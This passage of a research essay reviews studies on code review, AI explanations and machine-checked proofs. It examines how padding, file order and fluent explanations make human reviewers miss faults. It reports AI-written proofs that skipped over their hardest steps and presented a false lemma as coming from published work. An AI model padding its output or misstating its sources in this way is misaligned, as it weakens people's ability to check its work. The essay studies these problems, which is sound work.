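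The experiment also can't separate the effect of length from that of intricacy. Change A was twice as long as change B but contained a lot of code that had only moved, while B had the more complex algorithm. Reviewers found 35% of the faults in each. Everyone reviewed the small change first, so tiredness could have contributed to the apparent effect of size, although reviewers caught the swapped values about as often in their second large review as in their first. The results exclude 37 people who gave up during the large reviews. The remaining 50 were probably more patient than average, so the true effect of size may be larger.

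Both large changes were real improvements to the editor, so none of their extra code was padding. The result applies to padding only if reviewers have to read padding to recognize it.

Reviewers may often be able to skip parts of a change safely. In *An Industrial Case Study on Shrinking Code Review Changesets through Remark Prediction*, Baum, Herbold and Schneider (2018) used a German software company's review records to predict which parts of a change would draw no remarks. Reviewers there could have skipped 25% of the parts and lost about 1% of their remarks. Simple rules about syntax accounted for much of this reduction. The study counted only problems that the company's reviewers had noticed, so a fault they overlooked in a skippable part wouldn't appear as a loss.

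### Splitting a change without shortening it

If large changes hide faults, splitting them is a natural remedy. di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The effects of change decomposition on code review* with 28 professional developers and graduate students. The code was a small Java version of an arcade game, which the participants got to know by adding three features before they reviewed anything.

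They then reviewed two unrelated changes. One gave an enemy character new behavior, and the other moved a shared method into a common parent class. Fourteen people saw both changes in a single pull request, and the other fourteen saw them in two. Both groups read the same code, about 100 lines in seven files, with the same three planted faults and no time limit.

| | One mixed request | Two separate requests | p-value |
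|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found (of 42 possible) | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 853 seconds | 802 seconds | 0.66 |

The group that reviewed the change as separate requests found slightly fewer faults than the group that reviewed it whole, a difference that could easily be chance. Splitting the change didn't make the review noticeably faster either.

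With 28 participants, the null result doesn't rule out a real benefit. Based on the averages and standard deviations, a rough 95% interval for the effect of splitting runs from about 0.8 fewer faults found per person to 0.4 more, out of three. At the upper end, reviewers would find 60% of the faults instead of 48%, which is a useful gain but only half the gap of 24 percentage points between small and large changes in Baum and colleagues' experiment.

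The fall in false alarms is the one positive finding. In one false alarm, a reviewer of the mixed request reported that only one class used a particular method, when other classes used it too. Fewer false alarms save the author time and make reviewers less likely to reject correct code. But the count fell only from six to one, and di Biase and colleagues did not correct for testing several outcomes, so the finding needs to be replicated.

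Di Biase and colleagues cite a more encouraging earlier study by Tao and Kim (2015), in which students did better on review tasks when the changes were untangled, and took about the same time. The two studies used different tasks and split changes in different ways, and neither settles the question.

The two experiments on size are compatible. Baum and colleagues compared 31 lines of code with several hundred, while di Biase and colleagues kept the amount of code small and constant. Splitting a bloated AI-written change into five requests still leaves the reviewer with all of its lines. Deleting the unneeded lines might help more, but neither experiment tested that.

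### The position of a fault

Extra code also changes when a reviewer reaches a fault. In a study that Bacchelli (2022) describes, reviewers started with the first file on the list in more than half of reviews, and nearly 40% of their moves between files were to the next one on the list. Most review tools list files alphabetically, so a file's name can affect how tired the reviewer is when reading it.

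Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether file order affects what reviewers catch. They wrote a Java change with five files of similar length and planted one fault in the first file and a different one in the last. For about half of the 106 participants, they renamed the files to swap those two positions, so only the order of the code differed between the groups.

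The first fault was a missed corner case. According to a comment, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get a 10% discount, but the code checked whether the level was greater than 2, so customers at level 2 got no discount. The second was a missing "break" statement, which made the program charge British customers double the intended shipping cost.

| Participants who found the fault | Its file came first | Its file came last |
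|---|---|---|
| Missed corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Moving the corner case from the first file to the last cut the odds of finding it by 64%. The effect on the missing "break" was in the same direction but too small to distinguish from chance. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, which suggests that the later file got less attention.

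Because the total length never changed, this experiment isolates one way padding could do harm. If an AI model adds a validation file that comes alphabetically before the faulty one, some reviewers will reach the fault later and spend less time on it. Padding after the fault shouldn't have this effect, though it could still lead a reviewer to hurry.

### File order and review size in real projects

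Records from real projects cover far more reviews than an experiment can, but they contain no planted faults, so researchers have to rely on indirect signs that reviewers missed something. Fregnan and colleagues examined 219,476 pull requests on GitHub and found that files appearing later in a pull request received fewer comments, even after adjusting for the number of changed lines and whether a file contained tests. Reviewers may have scrutinized the later files less, or those files may have had fewer problems.

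Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, examined whether a file's position in a pull request's file list was related to later bug fixes. Their data covers 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. Among files that developers modified again in the next pull request, the new modification was part of a bug fix for 56.7% of those that had been listed first and 61.5% of those that had been listed thirtieth. The effect is tiny, since files later involved in a bug fix had an average position of 8.95, compared with 8.58 for the rest.

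The share of files involved in later fixes fell and then rose as pull requests got larger. It was above 60% for pull requests with two or three files, 35.1% for those with ten, and above 59% for those with more than twenty. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context and very large ones overwhelm them. That may be right, but small pull requests are often bug fixes, and a file that has just been fixed may well need another fix soon. A later fix also doesn't prove that the reviewed change contained the fault. These figures are therefore poor evidence that a two-file change is harder to review than a ten-file one.

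Their result on attention is easier to interpret. Each additional file in a pull request reduced the odds that any given file would receive a comment by 8.7%. If that rate holds, ten more files cut the odds by about 60%. Yet files that received comments were slightly more likely to be involved in a later bug fix, presumably because reviewers comment more on difficult code. The number of comments therefore can't be used to measure how many faults reviewers caught.

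Baum and colleagues describe a similar problem in older project data. Rigby and colleagues (2014) found that reviewers of larger changes took longer and reported more faults. Large changes usually contain more faults, so reviewers can find more and still miss a larger share. Without planted faults, researchers don't know the total, so they can't calculate the share missed.

### Perceived difficulty is a poor guide to missed faults

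Reviewers' reports are much easier to collect than counts of missed faults, but the two often don't match. The students in the Java experiment judged 10 of the 14 patterns to be more confusing or less readable than the plain code, but only seven patterns had a reported rise in mistakes. At least three of the patterns they judged worse therefore had no reported rise.

File order shows the opposite mismatch. It strongly affected whether participants in Fregnan and colleagues' study found the corner case, but 73% denied that it had affected them, even after being shown both faults. Developers worry more about file order in general. *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), by the team behind *Does Order Matter?*, surveyed 1,355 developers. Of these, 63.9% were concerned that alphabetical order might make them miss bugs, and 57.6% said it made them switch context more. The paper also misreports Fregnan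 and colleagues' result, stating that developers were 64% less likely to detect faults in the last file. That figure is a reduction in odds, not probability, and it doesn't cover the other fault, for which position made no clear difference.

Baum and colleagues also varied the order of the pieces within their large changes. Twenty-six of the 50 reviewers thought the change with the worse order was more complicated, as the researchers had predicted. But the better order produced no statistically significant gain in faults found per hour.

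Reviewers who call code too complex may be reacting to who they think wrote it. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) describes an experiment in which reviewers explained their dislike of supposedly machine-generated code by calling it "too complex and less understandable", although people had written it. Tran and colleagues counted more objections to AI-generated C++, which could partly reflect the same prejudice if the reviewers knew which changes came from AI.

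### Experiments with AI-written code

Khojah and colleagues tested how labeling code as AI-generated affects reviewers. They planted faults in Python code that people had written before AI coding assistants existed, and labeled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Thirty-two practitioners from 20 organizations reviewed four files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file, while a camera tracked their eyes. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others.

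Reviewers looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% when the code was more complex. Their eye movements, which tend to be shorter when people read closely and longer when they skim, didn't change in length. Twenty of the 32 reviewers said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. Khojah and colleagues chose not to count how many faults reviewers found, so it's unclear whether the extra time helped. It may have, because an earlier eye-tracking study they cite found that people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs.

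A much larger study, *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), used code written by an AI model. It followed 917 students in an introductory C course at the University of Auckland. The students described a task in words and GPT-4o-mini wrote the program. If the program was correct, the system asked the same model to introduce a small, realistic bug, then checked that the new version ran but failed the tests. One bug started an inner loop at the wrong index, so the program no longer sorted a list properly.

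Students tended to fix these planted bugs by editing the code, and their next attempt often succeeded. When their own request had caused the error, they more often rewrote the request. The system ran the tests and displayed the failures, so the students already knew the code was wrong. These results are useful evidence about repair, but they don't show whether reviewers would suspect a fault when every test passes, which is harder.

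As of 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which people review AI-written code that varies in length or complexity while the fault stays the same. Wen and colleagues measured how often people accept wrong AI-written programs, but the two models they compared wrote different wrong programs, so the faults changed along with the structure. Holding the fault constant would test most directly whether needless complexity makes reviewers miss errors. Until someone runs that experiment, the argument that it does depends on evidence from human-written code, where larger changes are clearly associated with more missed faults, and on the assumption that padding affects reviewers the way other code does.

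### Automation bias and fluent code

If reviewers turn out to miss more errors in AI-written code than in human code, one possible reason other than complexity is automation bias, people's tendency to trust an automated system too much and check its work too little. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) describes two forms this bias can take in a review. A reviewer may accept something wrong that the system added, such as a duplicate routine, or fail to notice something it left out, such as a test.

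Another explanation is fluency. Human programmers' mistakes often look wrong, and a colleague who thinks differently may spot them. A language model produces text that is likely given what came before, so its faulty code also tends to look plausible, according to Spinellis. If this is right, a short, tidy function with sensible names could be more dangerous than a tangled one, because the reviewer sees no reason to slow down.

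Spinellis also argues that programmers who write a change themselves usually fail unless they first understand the surrounding code, whereas someone can approve an AI model's change without understanding it and may wrongly believe they do. People often overestimate how well they could explain how everyday devices such as sewing machines work, and Spinellis expects the same to be true of code. The argument is plausible, but it draws on psychology experiments about other subjects and offers no measurements from code review.

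The little direct evidence on automation bias is mixed. In its simplest form, the bias predicts that people spend less effort on code they believe a machine wrote, but Khojah and colleagues found that participants looked at such code for longer. Those participants knew that researchers were watching, however, and had no experience with the tool. Trust may build up over months of seeing a familiar assistant get things right. Bertram and colleagues, whom Khojah and colleagues cite, found that reviewers of supposedly automated patches looked less at the code and more at the tests. That could be sensible if the tests are thorough, but it would let a fault through if they aren't.

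Records of everyday reviews are inconclusive. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025, developers merged more than half of AI agents' accepted pull requests on GitHub without any human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen toward the rate for human-written requests, about 14%. The drop suggests growing caution, but a study by Yu and colleagues, cited in the paper, found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Agarwal and colleagues also show that the rate of independent review for agents' work is above or below the human rate depending on whether the person who asked the agent for the code counts as a reviewer. That person was the only one who examined the code in 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, compared with 21.5% for human-written requests.

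The missing experiment could test these explanations together. Researchers would take a faulty AI-written program and prepare minimal and padded versions that contain the same fault and pass the same tests. They would tell half the reviewers of each version that a person wrote it and the other half that an AI did. If complexity makes faults harder to catch, reviewers should miss the fault more often in the padded version, regardless of who they were told wrote it. If automation bias contributes, reviewers told that an AI wrote the code should miss the fault more often even in the minimal version. To test fluency, the researchers could vary the names and comments but keep the structure the same.

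The experiment would also have to control the fault's position, given what Fregnan and colleagues found. If the padding came only after the fault, reviewers would reach the fault equally soon in both versions, so any difference in how often they caught it would have to come from the extra length or the impression the code makes. If reviewers miss the fault 30% of the time in the minimal version and 45% in the padded one, about 160 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

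## How long explanations affect readers' trust and accuracy

Researchers have come closer to that missing experiment with written explanations than with code, because they can change the text around an answer without changing the answer. An explanation here means any supporting text that comes with an answer, whether or not it describes how the model reached that answer.

An explanation can make an answer quicker to check. Someone who would need twenty minutes to solve a problem may need only three to follow a worked solution and notice a bad step. But a detailed explanation can also discourage checking if readers take the detail as a sign that the model knows the subject. They may become more confident in an answer, or agree with it more often, without getting any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Researchers call accepting an AI system's wrong answers "overreliance", so the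 rate of overreliance is the false acceptance rate.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a strategic choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to lose from a mistake, though not always consciously. In a simple version of this account, a reader checks if

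c < p × d × L

Here c is the cost of checking, p is the reader's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that a check would catch the mistake, and L is the loss from accepting a wrong answer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missed mistake takes 60 minutes to repair and a check catches 80% of mistakes. A reader who thinks 10% of answers are wrong would expect checking an answer to save 0.1 × 0.8 × 60 = 4.8 minutes of repair work on average.

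| What the reader gets | Cost of checking | Reader's estimate of p | Average saving | Reader checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 20 min | 10% | 4.8 min | No |
| Short worked solution | 3 min | 10% | 4.8 min | Yes |
| Same solution, padded | 8 min | 10% | 4.8 min | No |
| Short solution in an expert tone | 3 min | 5% | 2.4 min | No |

Five minutes of padding raises this reader's false acceptance rate from 20% to 100%. The expert tone has the same effect without adding reading time, because it makes a mistake seem less likely. Across many readers with different stakes and patience, the rate would rise more gradually.

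Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the way out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. The highlighting did not clearly change overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, where finding a route unaided takes the most work.

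Other participants got the same route as a list of written directions ("left, up, right"), which took more work to use. Overreliance with these directions was higher than with the highlighted route and no lower than with no explanation. Among 114 people, raising the bonus for each correctly solved maze from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance.

These results depend on the fact that the AI's wrong routes always went through a wall of the maze, so anyone who followed one would find the mistake. When the researchers colored the part of the route after the wall blue, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version. A language model's explanation of a wrong answer may contain no visible fault, or one that only an expert would recognize. In that case d is close to zero, and even a short explanation isn't worth checking.

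### More words and more confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of language models' explanations. In their experiments, 179 people each read a language model's answers to 40 multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) and some with a short one (24 to 34 words). The rest had only a nine-word statement of the answer and how sure the model was.

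Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with a short explanation than in those with none, and most confident when the explanation was long. But they didn't get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The measure was the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for someone guessing. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and their analysis favored no real difference between the two.

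The models' internal probabilities did much better on the same measure, at about 0.75 to 0.78. When participants had to choose answers themselves, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Most of them knew little about the subjects, so they couldn't use the extra reasoning to find mistakes, though an expert might have been able to.

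*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) is often cited as evidence that verbosity hides errors. The researchers collected ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions and found that 52% contained mistakes and 77% were verbose. Twelve programmers, who could search the web and run the code, failed to recognize wrong answers 39% of the time. Seven of them said that the thorough, readable explanations had helped convince them. But the researchers didn't test shorter versions of the same wrong answers, so verbosity may not be why the programmers missed the errors. The answers came from GPT-3.5, so their error rate is weak evidence of how often current models make mistakes.

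A larger and better controlled experiment found a similar effect from having an explanation at all. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions, each with a prepared model response. They varied whether the response was right and whether it included an explanation. Explanations made people more confident in their final answers and more likely to agree with the model, whether it was right or wrong.

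In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. Agreement appeared to fall again with the most persuasively written explanations, perhaps because readers found them unconvincing.

### Length and the errors readers catch

The most direct test of how length affects error detection suggests that very short explanations can be a problem, as well as long ones. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 professionals judge 15 responses to critical-thinking questions. Seven of the responses were wrong. The responses ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them into three groups by length. According to their statistical model, readers rejected 25% of short wrong responses, 54% of medium ones and 31% of long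 ones. Accuracy on right responses stayed between 71% and 81% across the three groups.

This is weak evidence for an ideal length. Only seven wrong responses were split among three groups, and the questions differed between groups, so one unusually easy question could have produced the peak in the middle. The type of error also matters. Friedman and colleagues changed only the final conclusion, so a reader could catch the mistake by noticing that the conclusion didn't match the reasoning. A very short response may not contain enough reasoning for the mismatch to stand out.

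### The same reasoning in a different layout

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared four layouts of the same reasoning. It analyzed results from 125 undergraduates, who each used one layout to check ten solutions to grade-school math problems, with no time limit.

| Layout | Correct verdicts | Faulty step located | Average time |
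|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Text shown one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Lines of simplified code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Diagram of the steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

The first column is hard to interpret because nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected all of them would have scored 90%, higher than any group. The second column is better evidence because a student can't find the faulty step through suspicion alone. None of the differences in time between plain text and the other layouts was statistically significant.

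The three new layouts added a summary of the problem's facts to the plain version and gave each quantity its own color, so students could compare a number in the solution with its source. If these additions were part of what helped students find mistakes, they weren't needless.

Rewriting explanations in clearer prose may not be enough to help readers judge answers more accurately. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had 19 students judge answers to competition-style math problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. That drop is too small to mean much with so few students, but there is no sign that the justifications helped.

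The researchers found that AI models' verdicts agreed moderately well with the students', and then used the models as readers. They scored the models on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Simplifying the justifications and removing redundancy lowered scores by 0.06 to 0.08 on grade-school problems and had small, mixed effects on harder ones. Numbering the steps didn't reliably help either. Unlike AI models, people can lose their place or get bored, so these results don't rule out that better layout helps them.

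The helpful rewrites added new information. For math, a model compared the solution with several other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed, which raised scores by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones, which raised scores by 0.03 to 0.09. Nobody has tested these rewrites on human readers.

### Arguments for and against an answer

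Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using problems too hard for most readers to solve. They divided 125 high school graduates into five groups of 25. Each person judged four correct and four incorrect answers from DeepSeek-R1 to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy |
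|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument that it is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, the full reasoning trace, usually the longest of the texts compared, raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. Readers were as accurate with the trace as with the arguments for and against. These figures don't quite support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces persuade people to accept answers regardless of whether they are right.

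The two-sided explanation had the lowest false acceptance rate, so it is still the better choice when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be due to chance.

Participants were poor judges of which traces were useful. When they called a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they called a trace unhelpful, they accepted the answer only 36% of the time and judged it correctly 67% of the time, because most of those answers were wrong. A confusing trace was therefore a useful sign that the answer might be wrong, and developers could remove that sign by making the traces of wrong answers read more smoothly.

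### Text that helps a reader find an error

Under the cost-benefit account, added text helps if it makes an answer easier to check or makes the check more likely to catch a mistake. Padding does neither. Among the verbose answers that Kabir and colleagues examined, 46% repeated information, 33% gave unneeded background and 22% included irrelevant material. Readers have to get through this text even though none of it bears on whether the answer is right.

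A step is more useful when it is separate and shows its inputs, because the reader can redo it without redoing the rest. The highlighted mazes and the math layouts support this, though ordinary readers could recognize the error in both cases.

Sources help for a different reason, which is that the model didn't write them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, clickable sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people detected errors less well with a model-written explanation than with source documents or retrieved passages. They didn't trust the explanation more than the other materials, but it made them trust the AI that had written the answer. An irrelevant or invented source wouldn't help the reader in this way.

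Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only three of their 12 explanations of wrong answers contained contradictions. Participants in a claim-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also reported that mismatches between an explanation and the evidence helped them spot the AI's errors.

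Training a model on human preferences may remove the clues in its justifications that expose wrong answers. Zhu, Truong and colleagues studied wrong answers that AI readers had accepted before seeing a justification. For one small model on grade-school math, the justification led readers to reject 72% of these answers before the model's preference training and 60% after. The trained model got different questions wrong, though, so its remaining mistakes may have been harder to detect.

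A short statement of doubt can help too, if the model uses it at the right times. Steyvers and colleagues found that "I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence, and that readers judged answers more accurately when the wording matched the model's internal probability. But Zhu, Truong and colleagues found that adding doubt only to a model's least confident answers helped AI readers no more than adding it to every answer.

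A test case gives readers of code something to run. All twelve programmers in the ChatGPT study ran code from at least one answer, and participants asked for tools to run it in place. None of these experiments measured whether supplying a test case lowers the false acceptance rate. A test that triggers the fault probably lowers the rate, but one that misses the fault could raise it. The reviewers in the study by Wen and colleagues accepted wrong programs after watching them pass.

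## Long mathematical proofs and machine checking

Referees, the experts whom journals ask to check new results, have to read a written proof to check it, because it can't be run like a program. Most of the proofs they see are informal, written in ordinary language and formulas, with steps left out that an expert can fill in. The referee works out the strategy, looks for where the argument has to overcome the main difficulty, and checks that each step follows from earlier ones. The referee also has to check results borrowed from other papers, because the cited papers may not contain them.

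A gap is a step that doesn't follow. If the theorem depends on that step, it remains unproved, however careful the rest of the proof is. If a proof has 200 steps and a referee needs 15 minutes to check each one, finding a single gap that could be anywhere takes about 25 hours on average, and confirming that there is no gap takes 50. A referee who finds a gap then has to judge whether the author can repair it. The repair might take an afternoon or require a new idea.

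Even experts don't read everything. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow says he assumes a new proof is wrong until convinced otherwise. He also admits that he gave up on fully understanding several famous results and trusts the authors and other readers instead.

### Errors in AI-written proofs

The First Proof project gives AI systems research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the second round, in which four systems were given ten problems and produced 39 solutions of up to 12 pages each. Thirty experts graded the solutions, with at least two referees for each. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution passed, meaning that it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error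 counted as minor if the referee was confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it and that the correction would not need review.

Grading the solutions took far more human effort than producing them. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote its ten solutions in about six hours for $117. The referees met for two days at Harvard. If all 30 worked throughout, each solution took about one and a half days of one expert's time to grade.

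The referees repeatedly complained that solutions covered routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". One solution to a probability problem relied on a false lemma (an intermediate result) that it presented as a consequence of published work. The cited sources didn't appear to contain the lemma, and the referees constructed a counterexample to it. One correct solution to a computability problem was so pedantic that referees struggled to follow its reasoning. It introduced unnecessary notation and proved statements that no mathematician would bother to prove. Another solution to the same problem, which the referees rejected, used most of its length to verify an unnecessary hypothesis.

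In such proofs, needless detail takes up the referee's time, while the steps most likely to be wrong get the least explanation. That could easily lead referees to miss errors, but we can't tell from First Proof whether it did, because nobody had an independent list of the errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used 16 of the graded proofs to test automatic checkers, after excluding the system whose proofs were the most error-ridden. The referees had found 24 errors in 13 of those 16 proofs, but that count leaves out any error that every referee missed.

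### What Lean checks

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, tests every inference against fixed logical rules and rejects the proof if one fails. Authors can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of an argument, but Lean flags it, and a command lists the assumptions behind any theorem, including such gaps. Unlike a human reader, who may tire, the kernel checks the last line of a long proof as strictly as the first.

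Lean can't tell whether a theorem says what its author meant. People still have to read the theorem's statement and every definition it uses. Here is a definition of a prime number with a mistake in it, followed by the statement of a theorem:

```lean
def IsPrime (p : Nat) : Prop :=
  1 < p ∧ ∀ d, 1 < d → d < p → ¬ (p ∣ d)

theorem goldbach (n : Nat) (h : 1 < n) :
    ∃ p q, IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime q ∧ 2 * n = p + q
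```

The definition should require that no number d between 1 and p divides p, which Lean writes as ¬ (d ∣ p). Here d and p are swapped, so it requires that p doesn't divide any smaller d. A number never divides a smaller positive one, so every number above 1 counts as prime.

The theorem looks like Goldbach's conjecture, a famously hard claim from 1742 that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The faulty definition makes the theorem trivial. For example, 18 is the sum of the "primes" 9 and 9. Lean would accept a short proof along these lines because every inference in it is valid.

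A swap like this is easy to miss, especially in a long text, as Baum and colleagues found with code reviewers. With Lean, needless complexity in the proof doesn't raise the false acceptance rate, but needless complexity in the statement or its definitions still could. The same is true of formally verified software, where people have to read a specification.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released full or partial AI-written solutions to 372 open problems. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% came with complete Lean certificates, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which is normal for research at this level.

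A machine-checked proof can also establish less than the paper it accompanies. Later that month OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper. Both bounds refute the hypothesis, but a reader who wants to rely on the paper's exact bound has to notice that the Lean proof does not establish it.

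### 200,000 lines about spheres

The sphere-packing problem asks how densely equal spheres can fill a space. Maryna Viazovska solved it for eight dimensions in 2016, and a proof for 24 dimensions followed. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project, begun in March 2024, to translate the eight-dimensional proof into Lean. Gauss, an AI system from the company Math, Inc., completed the final stages in February 2026. According to the Lean community's account, Gauss had earlier filled 30 of the project's gaps, including a version of an integral that the team had struggled with for months.

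EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* reports that the AI system Gauss helped finish the eight-dimensional case in five days, and that the 24-dimensional case took two weeks and over 200,000 lines of code. Scientific American gives about 120,000 lines for the 24-dimensional case and quotes a team member as saying that Gauss received only the published paper. The two line counts may refer to different versions or include different files.

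The formalization made the results more certain. Live Science's *AI just verified a proof*, an opinion piece, argues that even a large team of specialists could not have reached this level of detail and certainty unaided. The formalization probably added little to anyone's understanding of why the theorems are true, since mathematicians already had Viazovska's papers. Few people will learn the argument from the Lean code. Reading its 200,000 lines would take almost 900 hours at 16 seconds a line, the pace at which Baum and colleagues' reviewers worked through their small change.

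People can trust the theorem without reading those lines, but they may need to read some to build on them. A later project can reuse a lemma only if someone can find it, it is general enough, and its definitions match those in the shared library. Math, Inc. (2026) expects that fitting proofs into a common body of knowledge will soon be a basic requirement, and says it will work with the library's maintainers to keep the code usable. As a first step, it had Gauss refactor the code, reducing it from a peak of 500,000 lines to about 200,000.

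So roughly 60% of the lines at the peak weren't needed to certify the theorems, unless the refactoring mostly put more code on each line. Some of the remaining 200,000 may also be unnecessary. A smaller codebase is easier to maintain, but the line count doesn't measure how many of the lemmas other projects could use.

### Whether a checked proof is enough

Mathematicians already treat machine checking as strong evidence of correctness. Fortnow had not personally verified the proof against the exponential-time hypothesis, but considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis was "toast" because there was a Lean proof and Anthropic had released its own refutation. Many experts would now believe a long machine-checked proof before reading it.

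Others object that correctness was never the main purpose. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. David Bessis's book *Mathematica* puts mathematicians' intuition at the center of the subject and treats formal proof as a tool for improving that intuition. In IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, Peter Scholze, another Fields medalist, also names human understanding as the goal of research.

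Fortnow's experience shows that people, too, can check a proof without understanding it. As a graduate student in 1985, Fortnow spent many hours on a handwritten proof of the switching lemma, a result about simple circuits, and felt sure of having checked every step. When Fortnow's adviser asked for the intuition behind it, Fortnow "had nothing". Fortnow really understood the lemma only years later, while working on a different proof of it.

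DeMillo and Lipton (2026) go further in *The Industrialization of Noise*, arguing that OpenAI's October release pollutes mathematics because unreadable manuscripts use up scarce human attention. Almost fifty years ago, they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing and reusing its proof. Some of the OpenAI manuscripts were hard to read. In a Mastodon post, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University as saying that a senior colleague found one so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin".

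The attention argument is strongest for obscure results. When AI systems settled famous problems in October, experts produced more readable proofs within days or weeks, but there are probably too few experts to do that for all 372 problems. Some publishers now record certainty and understanding separately. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which refutes the exponential-time hypothesis, has been formalized in Lean, but its page on the preprint site Hexagon is labeled "Human understanding: some parts".

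The two sides mostly agree about what Lean establishes but disagree about whether progress depends on people understanding the result. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 solutions could find many new uses for them, some practical. But Aaronson notes that this is a reason to keep human understanding central only if one doesn't want to leave understanding and applying the ideas to AI as well. Even someone who cares only about correctness needs to understand the subject well enough to tell whether the formal definitions are the right ones.

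### Simplifying an AI-written proof

If someone can shorten a proof and still prove the same theorem, the part they removed was not needed for correctness. A recent example involves two standard problems. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and textbook methods take about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and textbook methods take about n³ steps. Many researchers had assumed that no method could lower either exponent.

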